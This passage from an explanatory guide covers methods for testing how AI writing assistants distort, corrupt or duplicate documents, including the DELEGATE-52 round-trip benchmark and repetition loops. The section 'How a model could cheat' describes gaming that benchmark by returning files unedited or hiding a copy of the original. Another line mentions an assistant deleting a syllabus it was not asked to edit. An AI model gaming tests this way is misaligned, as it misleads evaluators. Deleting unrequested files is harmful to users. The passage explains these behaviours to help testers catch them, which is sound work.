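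The changes in wording are easier to measure. In general revisions, the models used 40–60% fewer pronouns and 57–90% more adjectives. When asked for minimal edits, they still used 31–56% fewer pronouns and 40–87% more adjectives. The students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

General revisions also contained 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones. The emotional shifts were larger when the models revised without the expert's comments, so the comments do not explain the shifts.

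The researchers also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They assigned 45 to write alone and let 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it little or not at all to produce text, and the other 27 relied on it heavily.

The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among people who wrote without the model. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them. People who used the model mainly for information or advice wrote essays similar to those written without it.

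The experiment assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let the model write, which would produce more neutral essays even if the model changed nobody's opinion. An earlier version of the study, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, had only 50 users, so some reports of the experiment give different figures.

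The result on satisfaction is probably the most useful one for testers. A survey that asked users only whether they liked the edited text would have missed the loss of voice, which the same users reported when asked about it directly.

### Checking whether the author's voice survives

An author's *voice* is the set of habits that make a text sound like that person, including favourite words, sentence patterns, jokes and examples. An edit can remove it without changing any fact. In one essay from Abdulhai and colleagues' study, a student joked that self-driving cars sounded like something from *Back to the Future*. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to expand the essay, kept the point but replaced the film reference with a phrase about "futuristic fiction" becoming "a tangible reality".

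In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) measured one part of voice, the traces that a writer's first language leaves in their English. They took 450 essays by learners with nine native languages and had GPT-4o guess each writer's native language before and after editing. They hid names, places and nationalities because these could reveal the answer.

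| Version of the essay | Word edits per 100 words, compared with an expert's minimal correction | Native language identified |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.0 | 88.9% |
| Expert's minimal correction | 0 | 85.1% |
| Automatic minimal correction | 9.7 | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to correct grammar | 26.3 | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to paraphrase | 54.2 | 28.7% |

Correcting the errors barely affected the guesses, so most of the evidence lay in phrasing and ways of presenting an argument. One Hindi-speaking writer kept beginning sentences with "As we know". The minimal correction did not change this habit, but the paraphrase reduced it, even though GPT-4o mini had been asked to preserve the original meaning and tone.

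BERTScore, a standard similarity score that uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts, was 0.924 for the grammar corrections and 0.847 for the paraphrases, where 1 is a perfect match. Uluslu and colleagues interpret these scores as a sign that the edits largely preserved the meaning. But one edit replaced "to learn English" with "to improve their skills", which could mean any skills. Average similarity can therefore be high even when edits have removed a writer's voice and changed a claim.

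Some writers would be glad to lose the traces of their first language, and how accurately it can be guessed measures only part of their voice. The essays were also short, averaging 193 words, and GPT-4o mini is no longer a leading model. But a similar method could test for changes of voice more generally. A tester can collect other writing by the same author, then show people who know that writing the original and edited versions, unlabelled, and ask which sounds more like it. If they choose the original nearly every time, the edit has probably removed something distinctive.

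A simpler check is to list the author's habits before the edit, as with commitments. The list might include contractions, use of "I", a recurring phrase, an anecdote and typical sentence length. A program can count most of these in both versions. The author should decide which habits matter, because an academic may accept losing contractions but not a carefully chosen metaphor.

### How readers see the author

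An edit can also change readers' opinions of the writer. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) therefore defines distortion as a systematic change in how readers perceive the writer or the writer's opinions, rather than as a difference in wording.

This definition covers changes that a list of commitments would miss. An edited complaint to a landlord may keep every fact and demand but sound as if a much angrier person wrote it. The definition also excludes many changes that a diff would count, because readers may form the same impression from two quite different sentences.

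The study used a new group of 8,798 readers to test whether such distortions affect how much people trust a writer and how easily the text persuades them. It also tested whether developers can reduce the distortions without making users like the writing help less. This matters commercially because a company that trains its model only on users' preferences could reward text that misrepresents those users. Small distortions could also add up, because people make billions of requests for writing help.

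A tester can use the same approach on a smaller scale. One group reads the original and another reads the edited version, without knowing whether an assistant was involved. Both groups answer the same questions about what the writer wants, how strongly the writer feels, how certain the writer is, and whether they would trust the writer. Each person should see only one version, because someone who sees both may look for differences that an ordinary reader would never notice.

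The author should answer the questions too, describing the impression they meant to give. If a hesitant author sounds hesitant to readers of the original but confident to readers of the edited version, the edit has changed the impression. The author may prefer the confident version, for example in a job application. In a scientific report or a witness statement, false confidence could lead readers to rely on something the author was unsure about.

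## Testing long sequences of edits

A user may ask an assistant for twenty changes to the same report over several weeks. Each time, the assistant starts from the version it last returned, so an error it introduced in the second edit is part of the text it receives for the third, and nothing marks it as an error.

Testing a long sequence of edits with labels is laborious because the correct text changes after every edit, so twenty edits need twenty sets of labels. A *round trip* avoids this work: the tester asks for an edit and then its reverse, so the correct result is the original document.

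### From one round trip to a relay

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), by Philippe Laban, Tobias Schnabel and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft Research, gives an accounting example in which a model edits the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The first request is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the second is to merge the files back into one ledger in date order.

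Suppose the ledger has 200 entries. The model leaves out a $40 train fare when it splits the ledger into category files, and writes $130 instead of $310 when it merges them. The final ledger has 199 entries, one of them with the wrong amount. A program can find both errors by comparing the final ledger with the original, so nobody has to write out what the category files should have contained.

The comparison can't show which of the two steps caused an error, and it misses some errors. If the model files a hotel bill under "food", merging the files by date returns the entry to its original place, so the comparison doesn't detect the mistake. A high score therefore shows that the content survived, but the category files may have been wrong.

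Since a perfect round trip ends where it began, the tester can follow it with another, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. Laban and colleagues call a chain of round trips a *relay*. The original ledger is the answer key for the whole relay, however long it is:

*Reconstruction score after k edits = similarity between the original document and the document after k/2 round trips*

Each request goes to the model in a new session, so it has no record of earlier requests. In VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, Laban explains that the models "do not know whether a task is a forward or backward step". A person could not take the same test, because they would remember their earlier edits, such as splitting a ledger.

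### How DELEGATE-52 works

The researchers built a benchmark, DELEGATE-52, around this method. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, including computer code, crystallography files, sheet music, recipes and fiction. Its 310 *work environments* each contain a real document of 2,000–5,000 tokens and usually 5–10 reversible editing tasks. They also contain *distractor files*, which are related documents that the tasks don't require. For example, one distractor for Hack Club's ledger is the club's expense reimbursement policy.

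For each kind of document, the researchers wrote a *parser*, a program that turns the text into a structured list of its contents, and a function that compares two such lists. The recipe parser lists ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, and neither does reordering the ingredients, but changing 200 g to 800 g can lower it a great deal. General similarity measures, including LLM judges, were poor substitutes for these parsers.

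The researchers checked each scoring function by removing parts of a document. If they removed a quarter of the parts, the score had to fall by at least a quarter. But the score is weighted, so a document that scores 75% has not necessarily lost a quarter of its words. For example, a ledger with every entry present could score badly if many amounts were wrong.

The main experiment put 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 edits. The models had no tools and returned whole files, so the scores mostly measure regeneration. The table shows seven of them, and its last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

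| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 74.9% | 66.0% | 53.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
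| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The three best models lost an average of 25%, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but finished 16 points apart, so a short test would not have shown the difference.

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a kind of document if it still scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52 kinds. Python code was the only kind for which most models were ready (17 of 19).

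### What the average hides

GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. If it had lost the same share of what remained each time, it would have kept about 56% (0.943^10). Its average loss shrank from 5.7 points in the first round trip to 0.6 in the tenth.

One likely reason is that the relays had to reuse some tasks, because most work environments had fewer than ten. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 finished at 66.9% when the tasks varied and at 87.1% when it repeated one task ten times. A tester who repeats one edit will therefore probably underestimate the damage from a realistic mix of edits.

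Another reason is that some documents are easier to preserve than others. Suppose half the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4% of what remains in each round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as GPT-5.4's. After ten, the half that degrades is down to about 30%, but the average is still 65% because the other half is intact.

Most of the losses were also sudden. The falls in GPT-5.4's score added up to an average of 32.7 points per run, and 26.4 of those points came from drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip. Such drops accounted for 81% of its losses, and for an even larger share in every other model. Only 55.2% of GPT-5.4's runs contained one, so in those runs the large drops removed an average of about 48 points (26.4 ÷ 0.552).

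A user would therefore rarely see a document degrade steadily. It might lose very little over eight edits and then a third of its score in the next two. Stronger models had large drops later and less often. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had a large drop in the first round trip, and 38.1% had one by the tenth.

A few clean edits at the start are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be safe. Large drops are also a reason to check the document after each edit, while the user can still go back to an undamaged version. If the user checks only at the end, they may find the damage after another ten edits have built on it.

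Early damage can also prevent later edits. In a sample of steps from round trips that scored below 20%, about 8% of the requests had become impossible to carry out, sometimes because an earlier error had removed the relevant text.

### Length, other files and tools

Several further experiments changed one condition at a time. The table gives GPT-5.4's results.

| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
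|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Without distractor files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| With a basic tool harness | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Size test: document of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| Size test: document of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

The size test used five kinds of document and no distractor files, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the other tests. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after 20. The documents were lists, such as playlists and calendars, which the researchers could shorten without making them incoherent. The largest was equivalent to about 7,500 English words. Results from a ten-page sample may not apply to a whole 50,000-word manuscript, although the score cannot keep falling at the same rate up to that length, because it would drop below zero.

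Distractor files barely changed GPT-5.4's score after one round trip but lowered it by 6.3 points after ten. Removing the files raised the final scores of the four models tested by about 3 to 8 points. If users normally work in a folder full of old drafts, the test folder should contain similar drafts.

Four models also ran the relay with tools, and all did worse. They lost about 6 more points on average, though GPT-5.4 lost only 3 more. The harness let a model read, write and delete files and run Python programs. It had no command for replacing a quoted passage, so a model had to either write a program to make a targeted edit or write out the whole file again. GPT-5.4 made 49% of its edits only by writing files and 45% only by running code. GPT-4.1 used only code in 10% of its edits.

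According to Laban, models can't yet write reliable programs on the spot for so many kinds of file. When they fail, "they resort to reading and rewriting entire files", he told VentureBeat. He recommends giving them narrow tools built for one kind of document, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger. The experiment therefore shows that access to general tools doesn't prevent damage, but it provides little evidence about how an assistant with a good find-and-replace command would perform.

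It also doesn't measure damage to other files. After each edit, the harness restored the distractor files, discarding any changes the model had made to them. An assistant that deleted a syllabus while updating lecture notes, as Claude did to William Baude, could have received a perfect score.

The researchers extended some relays to 100 edits by repeating the existing tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 72.9% after 20 edits in this experiment and 58.7% after 100, so it lost 27 points in the first 20 edits and 14 in the next 80. GPT-4.1 fell to 33.3%. All four models kept losing content, though the losses slowed.

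### Missing content, altered content and prose

To separate the deletions common in weaker models from the alterations common in the Claude models, Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as the entries in a ledger, before and after a round trip:

- *Loss from deletion = 1 − share of elements still present*
- *Loss from corruption = share of elements still present − reconstruction score*

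For example, if 190 of a ledger's 200 entries remain after editing and the score is 80%, then 95% of the entries are still present. Deletion accounts for 5 points of the loss and corruption for the other 15.

This method misses deletions that are offset by duplicates. If the model drops ten entries and repeats ten others, the count is still 200, so the method classifies the whole loss as corruption. A tester should match individual entries or paragraphs as well as counting them.

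The researchers also labelled individual failures by type, and the models differed less on this measure. Deletion made up 28% of the failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o. One deletion can remove far more than another, so counting failures can give a different result from measuring how much content they destroyed.

Models generally did worse on prose than on code. In single round trips by GPT-5.2, documents with repeated patterns lost less, and those with a high proportion of words such as "the" and "of", a sign of ordinary prose, lost more. Both effects were small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation each.

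The group that included creative documents contained more ordinary prose than any other and scored 94.4%. Structured records, such as ledgers, scored lower, at 91.5%, so prose was evidently not the only problem.

The models struggled with fiction, among other kinds of document, but the fiction scores need particular caution. A parser can list the entries in a ledger far more easily than everything that matters in a story, so the researchers adapted a separate method for evaluating creative writing. DELEGATE-52 also included only reversible tasks, so it could not include a request to make a scene livelier, which has many good answers and no definite reverse.

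### How a model could cheat

The easiest way for a model to get a perfect score is to make no edits. If it returns the ledger unchanged when asked to split it, and again when asked to merge it, every entry is still there at the end.

Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether the model had attempted the task in each of 12,409 editing steps from high- and low-scoring round trips. GPT-5.4 judged that the model had attempted all or part of the task in 93.8% of the steps. Unchanged files, empty replies and unrelated output together made up 3.0% of the steps, and 1.7% for the ten best models.

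In 16.7% of steps, the model carried out only part of the request. A half-finished edit is probably easier to reverse than a complete one, so the scores may be somewhat too high. The judge was one of the models in the experiment. It only had to decide whether a model had tried to carry out the request, which the researchers found easier to judge than whether the result was correct.

A model could also keep a spare copy of the original and return it when asked to reverse the edit. The researchers tried to prevent this in two ways. They excluded edits that only added text, because the model could reverse them by deleting the addition. They also banned any mention of reversibility from the requests, so that the model had less reason to save a copy.

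The judge had no separate category for spare copies, so its results don't directly rule them out. The risk would be greater if a developer trained a model on these tasks and rewarded it only for restoring the original. Laban and colleagues warn that such training could teach a model to leave documents unedited or hide copies in them, and suggest also rewarding it for following the instruction.

### How far the results apply

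Microsoft published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* in May 2026 to clarify its findings after headlines about AI corrupting a quarter of every document. The notes describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with a simplified harness and little human checking between steps. The test did not measure whether the models completed their tasks or whether users were satisfied. According to the notes, the loss after 20 edits was roughly 19–34% for strong models, and less than 1% on average for Python.

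Microsoft also says commercial products can reduce such losses by checking their own work and using tools made for particular documents. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such products, and its clarification doesn't measure how much these precautions help.

The test may also have been easier than real work because every instruction was complete and precise, whereas users often give vague ones and change their minds. Laban and colleagues expect longer conversations to increase the damage, but they didn't test this either.

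OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since the study, and those probably score higher. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o finished at 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, reached 71.5%. Laban told VentureBeat that if progress continued at this rate, models would soon reach the top of the scale. The benchmark is public, so a company can run it on the model it plans to use instead of relying on scores from April.

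### A smaller relay for a tester's own documents

According to Laban, a team that wants to build its own version of the test needs reversible tasks that resemble its work, a parser for its documents, and a function that compares two parsed versions of a document. His group reused existing parsing software for 30 of its 52 kinds of document. A tester can skip the parser for a report or contract, because a correct round trip should restore every word and an ordinary diff against the original will show any that changed.

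The tasks need more care, since an edit that looks reversible may not be. These four would suit the housing association's tenant survey:

| First request | Reverse request | Condition for an exact return |
|---|---|---|
| Write all dates in the form 2026-03-05 | Write all dates in the form 5 March 2026 | Every date in the original has the second form |
| Convert pounds to euros at €1.20 to the pound | Convert euros to pounds at the same rate | The original contains no amounts in euros |
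| Change "tenant" to "resident" throughout | Change "resident" to "tenant" throughout | "Resident" does not appear in the original |
| Split the report into one file per district, numbering the paragraphs | Merge the files in numbered order and remove the numbers | Each paragraph belongs to one district |

The paragraph numbers in the last task follow a method that DELEGATE-52 often uses. Splitting the report by district would destroy its original order, so the request includes an instruction to record it. Before testing an assistant, a person should try each pair of requests on a few pages to check that the pair restores the original.

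The selection should include tasks that reorganise the whole document. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse at splitting, merging and classifying text than at making local changes to wording. Average scores also fell from 94.0% for tasks with one operation to 82.6% for those with five.

The tester then runs the relay as follows:

1. Save the original and list its commitments.
2. Send the first request in a new conversation, with the files the assistant would normally have.
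3. Check that the assistant made the requested change, and search for a spare copy of the original text. Save the result.
4. Send the reverse request in another new conversation, without mentioning the first.
5. Compare the result with the original, and use the list to pick out changes of meaning.
6. Continue from that result with a different task, even if it contains errors.

Step 3 catches an assistant that does nothing. It can also catch an error that the reverse edit would hide, such as a paragraph placed in the wrong district's file.

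One relay is not enough, because large drops are sudden and may not appear in it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a large drop in 6.5% of first round trips, so a tester who ran ten separate round trips with it would have a 51% chance (0.935^10) of seeing none. Five relays of ten round trips each would reduce that chance to about 9%, since 38.1% of the model's relays contained a large drop. The tester should report the result of each relay as well as the average, and the round trip in which the first serious error appeared.

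### Edits that can't be reversed

Most requests to improve prose have no exact reverse. If an assistant shortens a chapter, it can't recover the missing sentences from the short version, and a new version that says the same thing differently might also be good. For these edits, the tester needs *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of the document, each with a list of what should be true of it.

*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why each checkpoint should be compared with both the original and the previous version. The researchers trained a model to make arguments more appropriate in tone, then applied it to its own output for 11 rounds. The share of arguments that a classifier labelled appropriate rose by 24 percentage points. Individual edits stayed close in meaning to the text they replaced, with similarity falling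 by only 0.068 over the rounds, but together they changed what the arguments meant. Fluency also fell.

A single sentence can drift in the same way. Suppose the housing report goes through three rounds of polishing:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | Most respondents who had reported a repair were satisfied with it. |
| After "shorten this chapter" | Most respondents were satisfied with repairs. |
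| After "use plainer words" | Most tenants were happy with repairs. |
| After "make it more direct" | Tenants are happy with repairs. |

Someone who compared each version only with the one before it might accept every change. But the original describes survey respondents who had reported a repair, while the last version seems to describe all 4,000 tenants.

The requests in a sequence should depend on each other, as they do in real work. Wang and colleagues included sequences of three to five such edits in their tests of LEDGER. In one, the first request is to add a definition to section 2, the second is to add an example of it to section 3, and the third is to refer to both in section 5. For the housing report, the requests could be to define "respondent", add a table that uses the term, merge two sections, and then shorten the result.

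After each edit, the tester should compare the new version with the previous one to see which edit introduced a change, and with the list of commitments from the original to see whether the meaning has drifted. If a request properly changes a commitment, the tester should update the list before the next edit. The tester should also give the list to any LLM judge. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, found that four judges approved planted changes of meaning 23–60 percentage points more often when the surrounding prose had also been rewritten, and that a short checklist cut these false approvals by 24–76 points.

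The checkpoint should cover structure as well as wording. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document editing by AI agents, found that agents often made reasonable local edits but lost track of the whole file. In one case, an agent edited individual pages of a PDF and left outdated or misplaced parts in the final document. In other cases, agents damaged headings, bookmarks or formulas. A tester can record the order of the sections and the number of tables, footnotes and cross-references at the start, then check them after every edit.

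When a checkpoint fails, it helps to continue the test on two copies of the document, one with the error left in and one with it corrected. The first shows whether later edits build on the error, and the second shows whether the assistant makes new errors anyway. If both copies end up with the same number of new errors, the first error probably did little to cause them.

The tester can also compare the result with a run of the last request alone, on a clean document of the same length. Suppose an assistant damages two protected sentences when it shortens the housing report as the fourth edit in a sequence. If it also damages two when it shortens a clean copy, the problem is probably in how it shortens text. If it damages none in the clean copy over several runs, the earlier edits are the more likely cause, and the tester can look through the checkpoints to find which one.

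## Finding duplicated output

Checking a document against a list of commitments will reveal a missing paragraph, but not a second copy of one. Duplicates need their own search, and there are three kinds to look for:

| Kind | Example from the housing report | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | "Tenants were satisfied with repairs" over and over, until the model reaches its output limit | The way the model picks each token |
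| Repeated passage | The section on complaints appears in chapter 2 and again in chapter 6 | A move, an insertion or a copying error |
| Restated point | Chapters 2, 4 and 5 each explain, in different words, that older tenants complained less | Writing each section without checking the others |

An assistant can duplicate a passage when asked to move it. For example, if a user asks it to put the complaints section before the repairs section, it may insert the complaints section in the new place without deleting it from the old one.

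Regeneration could also produce repeated passages because of how models copy. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to copy a text. Copying by position means taking the 500th token of the copy from the 500th token of the original. Copying by context means finding the last few words copied in the original and writing whatever comes next. This goes wrong when the same words occur in several places.

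Wen and colleagues suspect that models mix the two. They built strings from two symbols by repeating a short block up to a length of 1,000, changed some symbols at random, and asked leading models to copy the results. The fewer symbols they changed, the less often the models copied the string exactly. In other tests, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all miscopied many strings well within the length they could read.

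Real documents aren't written like that, but a contract may have five clauses that open with the same twenty words. A model that continues from the wrong clause could jump back and write a passage twice, or jump forward and skip one. The tests did not include prose, so they don't show how often this happens.

Restated points usually come from poor planning rather than copying. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found that systems that search the web and write long reports often relied on a few sources and reused the same material in several sections with slightly different wording. An editing assistant can also repeat a point if it adds a paragraph to chapter 2 without reading chapter 5.

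### Why a loop keeps going

A language model gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far. Once a sentence has appeared twice in a row, a third copy becomes more likely, and the third copy makes a fourth more likely still.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) documented such repetition in text produced by always favouring the most likely words. The paper introduced *top-p sampling*, now a common setting, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%, and then picks one of them at random.

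Top-p sampling makes loops less likely to start, but it can make them impossible to leave, as Chen and Wang (2026) show in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token sentence, and each token has a 95% probability of following the one before. If the model could pick any token, it would complete another copy with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, and five more copies with a probability of about 8%. With top-p set to 90%, the sampler discards every alternative because each repeated token passes the threshold by itself. The sentence then repeats with certainty, in what Chen and Wang call a *locked* loop.

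They measured this on eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by feeding each model up to 200 copies of a sentence. Depending on the model, half the sentences had locked after 5 to 71 copies.

Letting the model choose from all the tokens prevents locking, because the chance of escaping a loop is never zero, but the loop may still last a long time. With no top-p limit and fairly low randomness, 53 of 360 outputs from Qwen3-4B looped until they reached the length limit, compared with 59 at its normal settings. The chance of escape was often too small to end the loop within 3,000 tokens.

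### Counting repeated text

The simplest measure of repetition is the share of n-grams that have already appeared:

*Repeated share = 1 − number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams*

*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) illustrates the count with the word "banana". Its two-letter strings are ba, an, na, an and na. Only three are distinct, so two of the five, or 40%, are repeats. The longest repeated string is "ana", which occurs twice, and the two occurrences overlap.

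When a model gets stuck in a loop, a very high share of its output is repeated. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports that 69.3% of the three-token runs in a base model's long outputs were repeats, as were 68.7% of the four-token runs. The two figures are close because almost all the repetition came in long stretches. If the model had only reused short phrases, the four-token figure would have been clearly lower.

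A program can find the loop by looking for consecutive copies of the same text. Chen and Wang count a loop when a sequence of at least four tokens occurs at least five times in a row and the copies cover at least 60 tokens. This rule does not flag an ordinary list but would flag a sentence repeated until it fills a page.

A repeated passage barely changes the average, so finding one needs a different approach. Suppose the housing report has 8,000 words and 17 tables, each followed by the same 17-word note on how to read it. A user asks the assistant to move a 200-word section, and the assistant copies the section to its new place but doesn't delete the original. The table for this example uses runs of eight words.

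| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 8,000 | 8,200 |
| Eight-word runs | 7,993 | 8,193 |
| Runs that repeat an earlier one | 160 | 353 |
| Repeated share | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| Longest repeated string | 17 words | 200 words |

All 160 repeats in the original come from the note, which contains ten eight-word runs and appears 17 times, so 16 of its copies count as repeats. The tester should subtract these 160 because they are deliberate. That leaves 193 new repeats from the section that now appears twice. In a 50,000-word manuscript, duplicating the same section would add only about 0.4 percentage points to the repeated share, but the longest repeated string would still be 200 words.

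Subtracting one total from the other can hide a problem. If the assistant had also deleted the note from ten tables, the number of repeats would have risen by only 93, and the deletions would have looked like an improvement. It is safer to subtract separately for each run:

*Extra copies = copies after the edit − copies before it*

If a run is new, the tester subtracts one instead of zero, because its first appearance is not a duplicate. Negative results should go on a separate list of missing repeats, since the assistant may have cut a warning or a refrain that the author wanted. A correctly moved section has no extra copies, because it occurs once both before and after the edit.

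*How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, in records on 167,034 patients, between text that a model copied from its input and text that the model itself wrote more than once. In answers to questions about risk, 51.3% of the tokens were repeats of the model's own text, compared with 19.8% in a task that involved picking out names and terms. These repeats were across patients rather than within one document. Some were legitimate, because two patients can need the same answer, so deleting every duplicate would have removed correct information.

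### What counts as normal repetition

A newly written document has no earlier version to compare it with, so the tester must compare it with human writing of the same kind and length. Tanaka-Ishii compared stories by four GPT models with books of matching length from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright works. Each model wrote 100 stories, with average lengths ranging from 35,000 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 601,000 for GPT-5.

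Human writers also repeat themselves. In *The Hermit of Far End*, a novel of about 587,000 characters, some strings of nearly 60 characters occur more than once. A tester who flagged every repeated eight-word phrase in a novel would probably have to read many harmless ones.

The older GPT models produced longer repeated strings than human authors did, but GPT-5's were about as long as those in the human-written books. Checking for the longest repeated string may reveal a pasted section, but it no longer distinguishes GPT-5's writing from people's.

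A measure based on all the repeated strings still did. As the strings got longer, the number of different ones grew faster in GPT-5's stories than in the books. Tanaka-Ishii suggests that human authors return more to wording and structures they have already established, while the models rely more on what they have just written. The study doesn't establish the cause, but it suggests that less repetition is not always better. A novelist may want a phrase from chapter 1 to return in chapter 20, and an assistant that rewords it would be making an unauthorised edit.

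### Comparing paragraphs and claims

Counting exact runs misses text that the assistant has slightly reworded. If it copies a passage and changes every eighth word, the two versions have no eight-word run in common. A comparison of paragraphs can still match them:

*Overlap = different words found in both paragraphs ÷ different words in the shorter one*

For example, if a paragraph has 60 different words and the copy replaces eight of them, the overlap is 52 ÷ 60, or 87%. A 500-paragraph manuscript has 124,750 pairs of paragraphs, but a program can compare them all quickly.

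Common words such as "the" make unrelated paragraphs look similar, so it helps to give rare words more weight. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) uses TF-IDF, a standard method for this, to find duplicate claims in medical research. It treats two claims as the same when their weighted similarity passes a threshold. This is meant to keep a finding that many papers repeat from looking stronger than it is. A report that presents one survey result in three sections could mislead readers in the same way.

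Any comparison of words misses some duplicates and flags some sentences that aren't duplicates. "Older tenants complained less" and "Complaints were rarer among residents over 65" make the same point with almost no words in common, so the comparison would miss the repetition. It would flag "The association interviewed 2,200 tenants in 2021" and "The association interviewed 800 tenants this year", which report different facts in mostly the same words.

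To find restated points, the tester can list each section's claims and their locations, group those that mean the same, and decide whether each repeat has a purpose. A summary should repeat the main findings, and a later chapter may need to repeat a definition. *Nomad* (2026) first removes sections that repeat others by design, then has an LLM judge score every remaining pair of sections from 0 to 4. The judge must also identify the repeated content so a person can check it.

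Fan and colleagues scored pairs of paragraphs on a similar scale, where 4 means no repetition. They collected 100 reports from each of four commercial systems in August and early September 2025 and had GPT-4o judge them.

| System | Average length in tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 3.71 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 3.52 |
| Qwen | 5,467 | 3.50 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 3.15 |

The system with the longest reports repeated itself most, and the one with the shortest repeated itself least. Four systems are too few to prove that length was the cause, and all four have probably changed since.

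On a typical report, the judge's score differed from the three experts' average by 0.31, more than the gaps between Perplexity, OpenAI and Qwen. Averaging over 100 reports would cancel some of that error, but not a consistent bias. The researchers had also adjusted the judge's instructions to match the experts on the same 120 reports they used to measure agreement, so the judge may agree less with experts on new reports.

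Averaging also hides serious duplicates. If 29 pairs score 4 and one identical pair scores 0, the average is still 3.87. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues judged at most 30 pairs per report. A report with 38 paragraphs to compare has 703 pairs, so 30 pairs chosen at random would have only a 4% chance of including a single duplicate pair. A cheap word comparison can narrow the search, but it will miss points restated in entirely different words. Comparing whole sections is a more practical way to find those, because ten sections have only 45 pairs. The tester should then read the lowest-scoring pairs instead of relying on the average.

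### How often models duplicate text

Most of the available rates of duplicated output are for loops, and they come from outputs much shorter than a report. In Chen and Wang's tests, which allowed up to 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured outputs such as tables and JSON, and Llama-3.1-8B in 16%. In prose, the rates were 0% and 7%. Larger models may loop less often. On another set of prompts, Qwen3.6-35B looped in 4.5% of outputs, compared with 15.6% for Qwen3-4B.

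*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) used very open-ended prompts and found degenerate text, often with long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of outputs. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. Rates may be quite different for requests to make a specific edit.

There is less evidence from longer writing. Fan and colleagues' scores cover reports of several thousand tokens, but they are averages, so they don't show the share of reports with a serious duplicate. *AutoFiction*, a platform for generating and reviewing long fiction, hosts 41 AI-written books. Early readers complained of "conceptual repetition", among other faults, but the platform's initial findings don't include how often it occurred.

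All these figures come from writing new text, not from editing. They don't measure how often an assistant will leave two copies of a section in an existing document. An assistant that never loops can still do this when it moves a section, by adding it in the new place without deleting the original. A tester can estimate how often this happens by counting extra copies in the outputs already saved from other tests. The sample should include requests to move, merge and insert sections, because these give the assistant more chances to duplicate text than a spelling check does.

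### How DRY stops loops

Software can discourage loops while the model is writing. Older methods penalise any token that has already appeared, including the line breaks, labels and bullet points that a document has to reuse. DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises a token only if it would continue a sequence that has appeared before. It is an option in llama.cpp and several other programs for running open models.

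Suppose a contract contains "the Supplier shall deliver the Goods", and the model has just written "the Supplier shall deliver the" for a second time. If each word is one token, DRY works like this:

1. It compares the end of the text with everything earlier and finds the same five tokens.
2. It looks up the token that followed them last time, which is "Goods".
3. It lowers the score of "Goods" by a penalty that depends on the length of the match.
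4. The model picks its next token using the adjusted scores.

At the usual settings, the penalty starts at a match of two tokens and grows by 75% with each further token:

*Penalty = 0.8 × 1.75^(length of match − 2)*

The table shows what happens to a token that would otherwise have a probability of 99%, if none of the alternatives has a penalty.

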